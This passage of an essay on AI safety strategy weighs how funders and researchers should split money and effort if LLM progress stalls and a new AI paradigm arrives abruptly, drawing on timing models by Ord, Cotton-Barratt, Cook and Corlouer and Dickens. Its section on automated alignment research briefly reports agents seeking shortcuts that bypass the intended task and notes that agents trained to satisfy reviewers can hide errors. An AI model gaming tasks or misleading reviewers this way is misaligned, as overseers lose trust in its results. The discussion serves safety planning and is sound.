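Software may need new parts even for a model with a related design. Wang and Reid kept the original code for fitting their lens, but they had to write an adapter and checks before they could trust the results. A dataset stays useful as long as a new system can attempt the tasks and some are still hard for it. After a long stall, a collection of difficult problems with known answers might still be useful, while a set of English questions about an AI's opinions might not.

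Researchers have moved quickly between model designs. Arthur Conmy, Joshua Engels, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan advised the CODI study, a short research sprint, and then all worked on DiffusionGemma. Nora Belrose helped invent the tuned lens and the Alice-and-Bob test, then applied both to recurrent networks. Such researchers know how their tools go wrong, which is hard to learn from the code. Wang and Reid needed no more than three data-centre chips, so computing power was less scarce than researchers who would doubt a tool's output when it was full of punctuation.

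Standards of evidence should last longest. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, re-examined a claim that Coconut solves puzzles about connected points by considering several paths at once and gradually narrowing them down. They found the reported pattern, but they also found it in a control model trained on the same schedule, with placeholders where Coconut has thoughts that feed into one another. Coconut hardly needed its thoughts on these puzzles, since removing them only lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, removing them lowered its accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

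In the same month, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) described the wordless steps of similar models as "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". To settle a disagreement like this, researchers can compare the model with one that lacks the supposed mechanism, then interfere with the mechanism and see whether behaviour changes. Neither step requires a transformer or a system that uses words, but researchers do need a second system for comparison and the freedom to experiment on both. If superintelligence follows the first impressive results within weeks, they may have time for only a few such experiments.

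## Deciding how much to spend now and how much to save

If a jump leaves researchers only weeks or months for new experiments, funders have to pay for most of the useful work before anyone has seen the new paradigm. But money they spend today may go to the wrong problem. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes five effects that bear on this choice. Ord was writing about threats to humanity's survival in general, when experts' median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

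### Five effects of timing

Of these effects, only nearsightedness favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Early researchers may study the wrong risk, take the wrong approach to the right one, or do work that others would have done later with better tools.

The other four considerations favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as those from earning a degree or running an organisation better. Growth means using labour or money to get more of it later, and Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth is the number of research stages that must be completed one after another, like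 the floors of a skyscraper, so extra staff can't shorten the sequence.

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while growth or course setting might produce ten times as much value. Together, these guesses imply that an hour of recruiting was about a hundred times as valuable as an hour of technical work. He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. One reader replied that a movement needs interesting research to attract researchers, and that people learn things by trying them out that they can't learn by theorising. Ord had allowed for early research of that kind, but only as a means to growth or better direction.

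A stall followed by a jump changes two of the effects, nearsightedness and serial depth. With smooth progress, nearsightedness fades a little each year, because each new model resembles the dangerous one more closely. During a stall, researchers would spend five more years learning about LLMs and perhaps learn nothing about what replaces them. Waiting therefore gives them less clarity than Ord's argument assumes. Serial depth matters more, because the work can't all fit into the warning period. If a safety method needs six stages of a year each and the warning lasts two years, researchers must finish four stages before it begins, however much funding they get at the end.

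### Early AI against late AI

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) expresses part of this argument as a formula. It compares work for a world where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for a world where it arrives in 20 to 70 years (L, for later).

His derivation starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that the answer is equally likely to lie in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by another 25, at ten times the cost. Success therefore grows with the logarithm of total effort, and one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant effort the problem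 will receive before the deadline. That gain counts only if the problem actually comes up, which has probability p. It also shrinks if work done today is less relevant than work done close to the deadline, which the factor n measures. So

value of extra work = constant × p × n / r

Cotton-Barratt treats the constants as about equal for the two problems. Dividing one value by the other then gives

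v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is inverted because effort is in the denominator. The more work others will do on late AI, the less an extra unit of work adds there. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked, to estimate each ratio.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
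| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total eventual effort, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. His colleagues thought early AI much less likely, but work on it was still worth about three times as much as work on later AI because so many people would have time to work on the later problem.

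That result assumes that today's work has no influence on how much others do. In his second model, work attracts more work, so effort on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who adds 1% to the total today leaves it 1% larger from then on. On a logarithmic scale, a lasting 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The cost of adding that 1% depends on how much work people have already done, h, which gives

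v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Here, work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned slightly towards more work on early AI. The inputs are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion, since the first model gives 0.12 with everybody's lowest estimates and 153 with the highest.

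### The formula applied to a late jump

Changing two of the ratios adapts the first model to a late but abrupt arrival. The new values are illustrations, chosen to show how strongly each feature of the scenario affects the result.

Much of the effort on late AI would normally come near the end, when the danger is plain and governments and companies join in. An abrupt arrival removes most of that surge. If that lowers r(L)/r(S) from 10 to 3, the result drops to 0.22 × 1.5 × 3, or about 1, and the two problems deserve equal attention. But a new paradigm also makes today's work less relevant to the late case. If that raises n(S)/n(L) from 1.5 to 5, the result returns to 0.22 × 5 × 3 = 3.3. The changes cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen, but the first does lower the result and the second does raise it. A ratio of 5 corresponds to a transfer fraction of 20%, the estimate for reading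 a model's written reasoning. At 35%, which is closer to the estimates for most of the methods, the ratio is 2.9 and the result is 1.9.

The probabilities have changed far more since 2015. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028. That alone puts p(S)/p(L) between about 0.5 and 1.9, with "soon" defined as little more than the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

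The next table uses the wider range estimated earlier, a 35% to 75% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031. Its direct column uses the ratios for a late jump, 5 and 3. The first growth column keeps the 2015 figure for past effort. The second assumes that nearly all past work went into present-day AI and that 35% of it carries over. Numbers above 1 favour work on early AI.

| Early case against late case | p(S)/p(L) | Direct | Growth, 2015 history | Growth, 35% carried over |
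|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2031 (35%) against any later AGI (65%) | 0.54 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| AGI by 2031 (55%) against any later AGI (45%) | 1.2 | 18 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| AGI by 2031 (75%) against any later AGI (25%) | 3 | 45 | 9 | 1.1 |
| AGI by 2031 (55%) against a jump after a long stall (2%) | 28 | 410 | 83 | 10 |

The first three rows overstate the contrast, since many later arrivals would be gradual or would still involve LLMs. Immediate technical work still looks much better aimed at early AI in every row. Recruiting and training, however, favor late AI in two of the four rows of the second growth column. So few people have worked on problems that a new paradigm would raise that adding to their number takes few resources, and in those rows this outweighs the lower probability of late AI. This case for recruiting and training disappears if the only late future that counts is a jump after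 a long stall, so a planner should look for growth that would help in any late future.

Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes that effort rises exponentially until it is needed. That assumption is weak here because a stall could make the field level off or shrink, and a recruit who leaves in 2033 would not contribute to the work in 2038.

### How fast to spend a fund

Neither formula includes the option of keeping money in the bank. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how much of its capital a single funder should spend each year. The funder can buy research or influence over the people who build AI, and unspent money earns interest. With their default numbers, the stock of research changes each year by

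gain in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of the existing stock

The exponent means that doubling the year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence works similarly, but it has steeper diminishing returns, loses about a quarter of its value each year, and gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve and little at either end. The best schedule has the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive.

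The table shows the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Actual spending in 2022 was at most 3%. But the harm from choosing the wrong rate varies a lot. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improves the outcome by at least 39% if AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, but by as little as 1.6% if AGI is likely only by 2050 and safety is hard. When Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was 4% to 6%, and the best two-step plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

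In this model, saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one is rarely the best policy. It can be best when three conditions hold: success is unlikely at first but becomes much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes are improbable, and influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. A late jump might meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful if tens of thousands of people could build the new system.

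Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI did not come until 2050, only 1% to 30% of research on LLMs would still be useful. Yet their model assumes by default that research loses 3% of its value a year, which would leave 43% after the 28 years from 2022 to 2050. The default is lower partly because it covers all research, some of which should last longer than LLM work, and partly because they mistakenly spread the loss over 38 years. Over 28 years, their guess for LLM research implies a loss of 4% to 16% a year, which weakens the case for funding such research early if AGI is far off.

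A change of paradigm would also make research lose value suddenly rather than steadily. Studies of LLMs might stay useful throughout a stall, because the systems hardly change, and then lose most of their value in a single year. A funder can avoid some of a steady loss by waiting, but gains little from waiting a few years when the loss is sudden, because the knowledge that would replace the old research doesn't exist yet. Influence loses value even faster. At a decay rate of 25% a year, only 8% of the influence a funder buys today would remain after ten years, and it would be over companies that might not build the new paradigm.

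The model ignores other people's research, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest flaw, especially for anyone who expects a long wait. If outsiders will do most of the work, one fund's schedule hardly matters. It is plausible that they will if progress is smooth, but if nobody foresees the danger, they have no reason to start. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the discount rate of 2% a year, which allows for catastrophes unrelated to AI, was much too high, and a lower rate would favour saving.

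The funder should spend faster than by default when each piece of research makes the next one more expensive, as in a field held up by a few hard problems. The same is true when research gets cheaper as it accumulates. The first result is unexpected, and Cook and Corlouer could not fully explain it, though it fits Ord's advice to start long chains of research early.

### A more patient model

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens reached lower spending rates. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend, and everyone dies if the total falls short of what safety requires. The funder knows neither that amount nor when AGI will arrive. If the median arrival date is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate rises to 5% for the first decade. If it is 100 years away,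 the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Most of the difference between Dickens's spending rates and Cook and Corlouer's seems to come from the value placed on money left over when AGI arrives. In Dickens's model, a donor who survives AGI's arrival can still do good with leftover money. An earlier version of the model gave that money no value, and the funder then spent a much larger share of its money each decade, sometimes all of it. Anyone who thinks donations will matter little after superintelligence should therefore prefer the higher spending rates.

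When a reader asked about labour instead of money, Dickens tried a quick variation of his model. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training brought a 20% return, and that the median date for AGI's arrival was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He doubted that he had modelled this correctly. Following this plan today would be reckless, because if AGI arrived before 2050, the field would be large but would have done no research.

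Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's both give the arrival date a probability distribution with one peak and a long tail. In Dickens's model, if the median date passes without AGI, the expected remaining wait grows and the best spending rate falls, from 5% to 1–2% with the ten-year median. A planner who expected AGI by 2031 and saw progress stall would therefore cut spending just as the plateau began. That is sensible if the stall shows that AGI is far away, but not if a new paradigm could appear at any time. A distribution with one peak for LLMs and another for their successor would fit the scenario better. Dickens also assumes that the funder can instantly turn any amount of money into research, which greatly understates the danger of a short warning.

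### What money can buy at different dates

Forethought asks which arrival date gives a person or a donor the most leverage, regardless of how likely each date is. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that experienced people who can start immediately have their greatest leverage over preventing an AI takeover if the date is early, while funders have theirs if it is around 2035. Work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover has the most leverage if AI takes ten years or more to arrive.

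There are two reasons for this split. First, Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, by 29% in one set of estimates and 54% in the other, mainly because a sudden early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore aim at 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The estimates are rough, and Forethought says it could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Second, an early arrival leaves too little time to turn large donations into trained staff and working organisations.

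Donors would gain less from waiting if AI arrived in a late jump than they would in Forethought's 2035 case. One argument for waiting is that a slow takeoff would let donors hire human-level AI researchers for an extended period, in almost unlimited numbers and at equal skill. After a jump, that period might last only weeks. Donors would still have time to build organisations, and their resources would still grow. Forethought estimates growth of 10% to 25% a year for the community that funds much of this work, which would multiply its resources by between 2.6 and 9 over ten years.

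Donors could also hire AI labour during the plateau, since LLMs would keep the abilities they had reached. *you should delay engineering heavy research* argues for postponing safety research that AI will soon be able to do cheaply. It makes exceptions for introducing research agendas and influencing policy, because ideas take time to spread. If LLM labour got cheaper as fast as chips have, a dollar would buy about seven times as much of it after five years, or about ten times as much if the dollar were saved at a 7% annual return. That is a strong reason to postpone routine engineering if AI will arrive late, though it doesn't apply to work that only people can do.

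*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, the funding platform Carol N writes for, prefers 30% to 50%. Spread over the roughly three and a half years from August 2026 to the end of 2029, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to 10% to 18% a year. MacAskill's rate is below almost everything in Cook and Corlouer's table, and Manifund's is in the middle of it. But MacAskill's donor would be waiting for an intelligence explosion that leaves time to spend money during it, and a late jump might not.

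*we need unhobbled donors* argues that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late, since organisations need years to build up staff and credibility. That holds if AGI is close. A comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly predicts that work aimed at early AI will transfer well to later dates, and better than work aimed at late AI would transfer to earlier ones. But if only 20% to 55% of the work's value survives a new paradigm, as estimated earlier, about half to four-fifths would be lost. A donor who gave everything by 2031 would then have little left to replace the lost work.

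### The size of a reserve

A simple calculation shows how large a reserve might be. Suppose that funders acting together spend a share x of their money by the end of 2031 and save the rest, which grows by a factor G. AGI arrives by then with probability p. If it arrives later, a fraction τ of the early work still counts. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, success grows with the logarithm of relevant effort, so the funders should choose x to maximise

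p × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(τx + G(1 − x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = p × G / (G − τ)

with an upper limit of 100%. A return of 7% a year makes G about 1.4, and τ is 35%.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Spend by then | Rate per year | Save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 47% | 12% | 53% |
| 55% | 73% | 23% | 27% |
| 75% | 100% | All within five years | 0% |

Cheap AI labour would justify a larger reserve. With G at 10, the middle row changes to 57% spent and 43% saved. But the calculation assumes that outsiders do little to prepare for any late arrival. In gradual futures, governments and new donors would contribute so much that the reserve would matter less. A reserve of about a fifth to a quarter therefore seems reasonable for the middle row. It would be useful in every late future, so the 2% chance of a jump after a long stall doesn't have to justify it alone.

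Where funders keep the reserve matters as much as its size. Cook and Corlouer estimated in October 2022 that effective altruists, who provide much of the funding for AI safety, had $32.3 billion. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune vanished the next month when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. According to Carol N, future donors who expect rapid AI progress already hold AI investments. These would pay off if AGI came early but could lose most of their value in a crash that started a stall. Money meant for a stall should therefore be in assets whose value doesn't depend on AI companies.

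Funders should also spend most of the reserve during the plateau instead of holding it for the warning period. Cook and Corlouer expect that extra money would buy very little additional research in the last months before AGI. By the Lindy formula, a stall under way at the end of 2031 would have a 26% chance of ending within five years through an advance as large as the transformer, and a 50% chance of lasting at least another 14 years. A more intensive search would shorten that wait. Paying out about a tenth of the remaining reserve each year would leave 59% after five years and 35% after ten, before any investment returns. Researchers could then begin long projects at once without using up the money early in a long wait.

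## Dividing research between current systems and unknown ones

Most of the researchers whom funders could hire today study LLMs. Funders who spend a reserve during the plateau can keep those researchers on LLMs and count on some of the work carrying over to a new paradigm, or pay some of them to study systems that nobody has built. The choice depends partly on how each line of research would help the people who face the new paradigm.

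### What each line would deliver

Most alignment researchers work on current models. If the paradigm changed, their methods would keep roughly 20% to 55% of their value, by the earlier estimates, and the researchers would still have long experience of how real systems misbehave.

A much smaller group works on theory meant to hold for capable agents of any design. They might ask when a system that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals. A correct answer would apply to a new paradigm from the first day, but researchers have few ways to check it on today's systems.

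Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his approach, which divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and could as easily learn to drive as to talk. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains a fairly fixed set of evolved rules. Byrnes thinks those rules supply the rewards that shape what a person comes to want.

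In *My AGI safety research—2025 review, ’26 plans*, Byrnes (2025) imagines the engineers who will one day build such a system. Their code has a slot labelled "reward function", and they fill it by trial and error, switching the system off whenever it misbehaves. This approach stops working once the system is capable enough. If the engineers notice in time, they will search the literature for a better reward function, and Byrnes wants them to find one. His plan for 2026 was to work towards pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, or a proof that no solution exists.

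He has two rough solutions and dislikes both. Developers could plant good desires in the system and hope they last, but the system would keep learning and discovering options nobody had considered. Or they could give it something like human social instincts. He worries mainly that such instincts may produce decent behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power.

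Other researchers could study several rival paradigms by repeating the same safety experiments on different designs, as some already do with recurrent and diffusion models. They would learn which methods still work when the design changes. *My research agenda and work* proposes the narrower approach of predicting how developers will add continual learning and better self-management to LLMs, and planning alignment for the resulting systems. It concedes that Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

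During a plateau, LLMs could run experiments for all of these lines, provided somebody could tell the good results from the bad.

### The case for known methods

In 2016, before LLMs existed in their present form, Christiano argued for studying AI built from known methods. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that AGI would be built this way, which he considered enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. Researchers could start immediately, because the proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as network design. He also guessed that an hour of work would matter about ten times as much if AI came within 15 years, when AGI would be more likely to use known methods.

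He argued that waiting for those details would have limited value. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on which design wins, and the most likely design has probability p. Someone who works on that design now has a chance p of being right, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most 1/p times as valuable. If p is 40%, the gain is at most 2.5-fold. This argument is weaker for a late jump, because if no successor to LLMs has more than a 5% chance, knowing the right one could make the work 20 times as valuable.

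Christiano's own experience supports his view. He expected that if known methods led to AGI, it would be mainly through reinforcement learning. LLMs instead learned mostly from text, but learning from human ratings, which he helped develop, carried over to them.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that the speed of takeoff changes what safety work involves. If progress is slow, AI will be a huge industry with obvious failures before AGI arrives. Companies will then do much of the alignment work themselves, and people worried about catastrophe should look for whatever companies will neglect. If AGI arrives abruptly, the danger never looks much clearer than it does today, and those worried people have to do most of the work. A late jump combines the two situations, because companies would put a lot of effort into LLMs, whose failures they can see, and almost none into the new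 paradigm behind the jump.

### Whether small advances add up

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that progress on small problems adds up while a field's central problem is unsolved. He argues that if current methods can't solve that problem, the smaller results they produce will probably be useless to the methods that replace them. A reader answered that medicine, computer chess and LLM development advance mostly through small improvements that combine easily. Wentworth replied that in such fields somebody had already solved the central problem. The reader's best point was that people often fail to notice when a central problem has been solved, so it can still be reasonable to bet on methods that don't obviously suffice.

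A mechanical engineer gave the example of designing a surgical robot, where the hard part is usually working out what the robot has to do, such as which tools it must hold and how far it must move. If those requirements are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. Anyone preparing for an unknown AI paradigm has the same problem, and working harder on the design won't reveal the requirements.

Wentworth and the first reader also disagreed about handing alignment research to AI. Wentworth thought people need to understand what carries over between paradigms, because otherwise they will accept AI research that looks right but fails after the paradigm changes. The reader thought people could judge an AI's trustworthiness in other ways, and that careful use of current methods might reduce the risk of the handover to about 25%.

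Byrnes agrees with Wentworth that researchers should prepare early. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says they should work out alignment and test procedures while the new paradigm is good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier. He thinks they are lucky that they can study brains now. He also complains that many colleagues agree, when asked, that AI methods might change before superintelligence, but then answer every other question as if they won't.

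### What AI did for alignment research in 2026

Byrnes doubts that AI of the new paradigm can solve its own alignment problem in time. An unaligned AI would at best want to impress people, and wrong ideas about alignment have often impressed people. He also thinks that by the time the new AI could help with alignment, it could easily invent superintelligence. That would take only a bit more trial and error, while alignment would still require someone to anticipate problems that had never occurred. He welcomes help from LLMs but expected them to remain tools rather than become researchers, and in July 2026 he was still arguing that they rely mostly on imitation.

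In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave LLMs a real alignment problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They scored each solution on a scale from 0 (the strong model did no better than its weak teacher) to 1 (it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

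The results only partly generalized. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding, but another idea failed on coding. When the team tried a third idea on production data for a larger Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was often correct, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

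In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents retrained small models, and their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

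The contest favoured the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The cost difference is still large enough to matter. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

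LLMs have already become more than the tools Byrnes expected for problems where success can be measured well. An unfamiliar paradigm would lack such a measure. As Chen and colleagues point out, agents have nothing to improve if nobody has built a benchmark for a failure, and nobody can build one for the failures of a system that doesn't exist. The agents also stayed close to published work. In the flattery experiments, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach. There is much less published work to start from on brain-like AGI.

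*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that design benchmarks, found that people still matter most in choosing what to try, and that current agents are poor at locating cheating within a piece of research. The evidence on whether giving agents ideas helps is mixed. Wen's team got better results by giving each agent a different direction, but in the August study, starting from a human idea made no difference.

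Honest agents could mislead people too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a common plan in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe. Many of these judgements have no clear right answer, and people make systematic errors in them. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. The agents also share parameters and training data, so a hundred reassuring studies might all contain the same mistake.

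The plan assumes a small gap in ability between generations, and a new paradigm breaks that assumption. The last LLM would have to judge a far more capable system that learns in a different way, with no intermediate models to practise on. Byrnes's doubt therefore still holds for the months after a jump. During a plateau, however, LLMs would have years to help and could take over much of the measurable work on current systems. That would free people to work on less well-defined problems, as Wen's team hopes.

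### A worked example with 100 researchers

Suppose x of 100 researchers study current systems and the others prepare for a different paradigm. The late, abrupt case has probability q, and in it a fraction t of the work on current systems still counts. As in the spending calculations, success grows with the logarithm of useful effort, so the planner should maximise

(1 − q) × ln(x) + q × ln(tx + 100 − x)

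Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 100 × (1 − q)/(1 − t)

with a maximum of 100. If q is 20% and nothing carries over, 80 researchers should study current systems. If 10% carries over, 89 should. The table shows how many should work on other paradigms.

| Chance of the late, abrupt case (q) | t = 0 | t = 10% | t = 20% | t = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
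| 20% | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 35 | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 44 | 38 | 23 |

Separate research on unknown systems is worthwhile only if the fraction of current-systems research that transfers to them is lower than the probability of an abrupt jump after a long stall. With that probability estimated at 2% and the transfer fraction at 20% or more, no researchers should move away from current systems.

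By this measure, the field doesn't look negligent even if, as Byrnes estimates, over 95% of it expects LLMs to lead to superintelligence. Having 95 of 100 researchers study LLMs is the best split when q is 5% and nothing carries over, or when q is 24% and t is 20%. But his figure describes what researchers expect rather than what they work on, and some who expect LLMs to succeed may do theory that would still apply to a different kind of system.

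The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Three changes favour more separate work.

- **Help that comes only with smooth progress.** If progress is smooth, companies and their AI agents will add a lot of effort on current systems. Let that extra effort equal A researchers. The best x then falls by q × A. With q at 10% and t at 35%, the first researcher should move once A passes 385, and with A at 600 about 22 should move. With q at 2%, A would have to exceed 2,500.
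- **Uneven transfer.** A transfer fraction of 35% might mean that about a third of the problems carry over completely and the others not at all. If success in the late case needs progress on both kinds, about 7 researchers should work on the second kind when q is 10%, and about 1 when q is 2%.
- **Separate work that also helps with LLMs.** If half of it does, the number who should move rises from 11 to 31 when q is 20% and t is 10%.

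The first change follows from Shlegeris's argument. Cheap AI labour makes a large A plausible, but LLM agents would also be available during a stall, so some of that help would come in both cases.

Uncertainty about the paradigm, by contrast, reduces the number of researchers the planner should move to separate work. If that work is useless unless the researchers guess the paradigm correctly, the planner should multiply q by the chance of a correct guess. With q at 20% and t at 5%, the formula gives 16 researchers. If they have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly, it gives 5.

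### Two portfolios

Greenblatt's 10% is a more useful value for q here than 2%, because it includes jumps that interrupt steady LLM progress. The second column below uses q = 10%, t = 35% and A = 600. The division among the smaller lines is a judgement.

| Line of research | What it would deliver after a change of paradigm | Smooth progress | Allowing for a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current models | Methods that partly carry over; experienced staff | 88 | 70 |
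| Benchmarks and checks for AI researchers | Cheap labour for any problem with a reliable measure | 8 | 8 |
| Theory for any capable agent | Results that don't depend on the design | 3 | 6 |
| Safety of brain-like AGI | Candidate reward functions; a list of likely failures | 0 | 8 |
| Comparison of rival paradigms | Evidence about which methods survive a change | 1 | 8 |

Most researchers would still study current models in either portfolio. Companies already sell LLMs with looped computation, so research comparing paradigms also helps if progress is smooth, and it therefore gets as many people as research on brain-like AGI. Someone who keeps q at 2% and expects problems to transfer unevenly would move one or two people, which might still double the number working on brain-like AGI.

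Individual researchers don't need to copy this split. In the 80,000 Hours (2026) interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says the field should cover every plausible date while each person specialises. He estimates that a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first, and says this is worth accepting if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good. Work on brain-like AGI needs that sort of commitment, because a researcher may spend years learning neuroscience before contributing anything.

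### Wrong guesses and untested theory

Eight people working on brain-like AGI could all be preparing for the wrong paradigm, though less of their work would be wasted if the real one belonged to the same family. *Foom & Doom 2* places brain-like AGI among systems that learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and keep a running estimate of future reward. Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AGI are more like those of MuZero, a game-playing program, than those of LLMs. A good reward function might therefore help with many reward-driven systems, even if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex. It would help much less if the next paradigm had no reward function.

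Theory can go wrong for years without anyone noticing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 ended that belief. Alignment theorists may never get a comparable experiment, because the decisive test would involve a dangerous system.

Byrnes finds neuroscience much easier than alignment, partly because neuroscience has plenty of experimental evidence and brain-like AGI has none. In 2025 a colleague found a critical mistake in his draft on social drives, and he rethought and rewrote all of it. With so few people in the area, such mistakes could easily go unnoticed. Funders could pay a second group to look for flaws in each proposal, and ask theorists to predict how small reward-driven agents will behave before anyone trains them. Success with small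 agents would not prove that an idea works at human level, but failure would rule out some bad ideas cheaply.

### Research that speeds up the new paradigm

People who try to make a brain-like system safe may also learn how to build one. In the conclusion of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes gives five stars to research on how human social instincts arise and minus five to research on the details of the brain's learning algorithm. He wants people to know, long before anyone can build such a system, whether and how they could use it safely. If the learning algorithm were worked out first, developers would have a powerful learner without knowing what to reward.

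The boundary between the two is hard to keep to. Steven Byrnes took a star off his rating of another research programme because parts of it came too close to the learning algorithm. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he describes refusing to tell other safety researchers how he thinks AGI will work, because his ideas are either wrong or likely to speed up its development. When they object that the answers would help them do safety research, he tells them to work on something else until an AI researcher publishes the missing idea, which he expects to happen anyway.

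If he keeps an idea private, other people can't find the flaws in it, and safety work that depends on it is delayed, perhaps until little time is left. But the harm from accelerating AI could be large. Suppose preparation cuts the danger in the late case by 10%, but also raises the chance of that case from 10% to 11%. The two effects almost cancel, since 11% × 0.9 is 9.9%. Research that merely brings the jump forward also leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

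Project titles are a poor guide to this risk. Byrnes says that people trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful already describe their work with words like "robustness", "controllability" and "interpretability", and he thinks most of them are sincere. Funders should ask what a competent engineer could build after reading the results. A reward function is fairly safe to publish because it is little use without the learner. A comparison of rival paradigms is riskier if it shows which design learns fastest. In that case, researchers could publish the safety results and withhold the training details. Someone outside the project should decide what to publish, because the people who did the work will usually want to share it.

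## Keeping a research field alive through a stall

All of these lines of research need people still working on them when the new paradigm appears. A stall could last ten years, and donors and students may lose interest in a danger that seems to be receding.

### People and money

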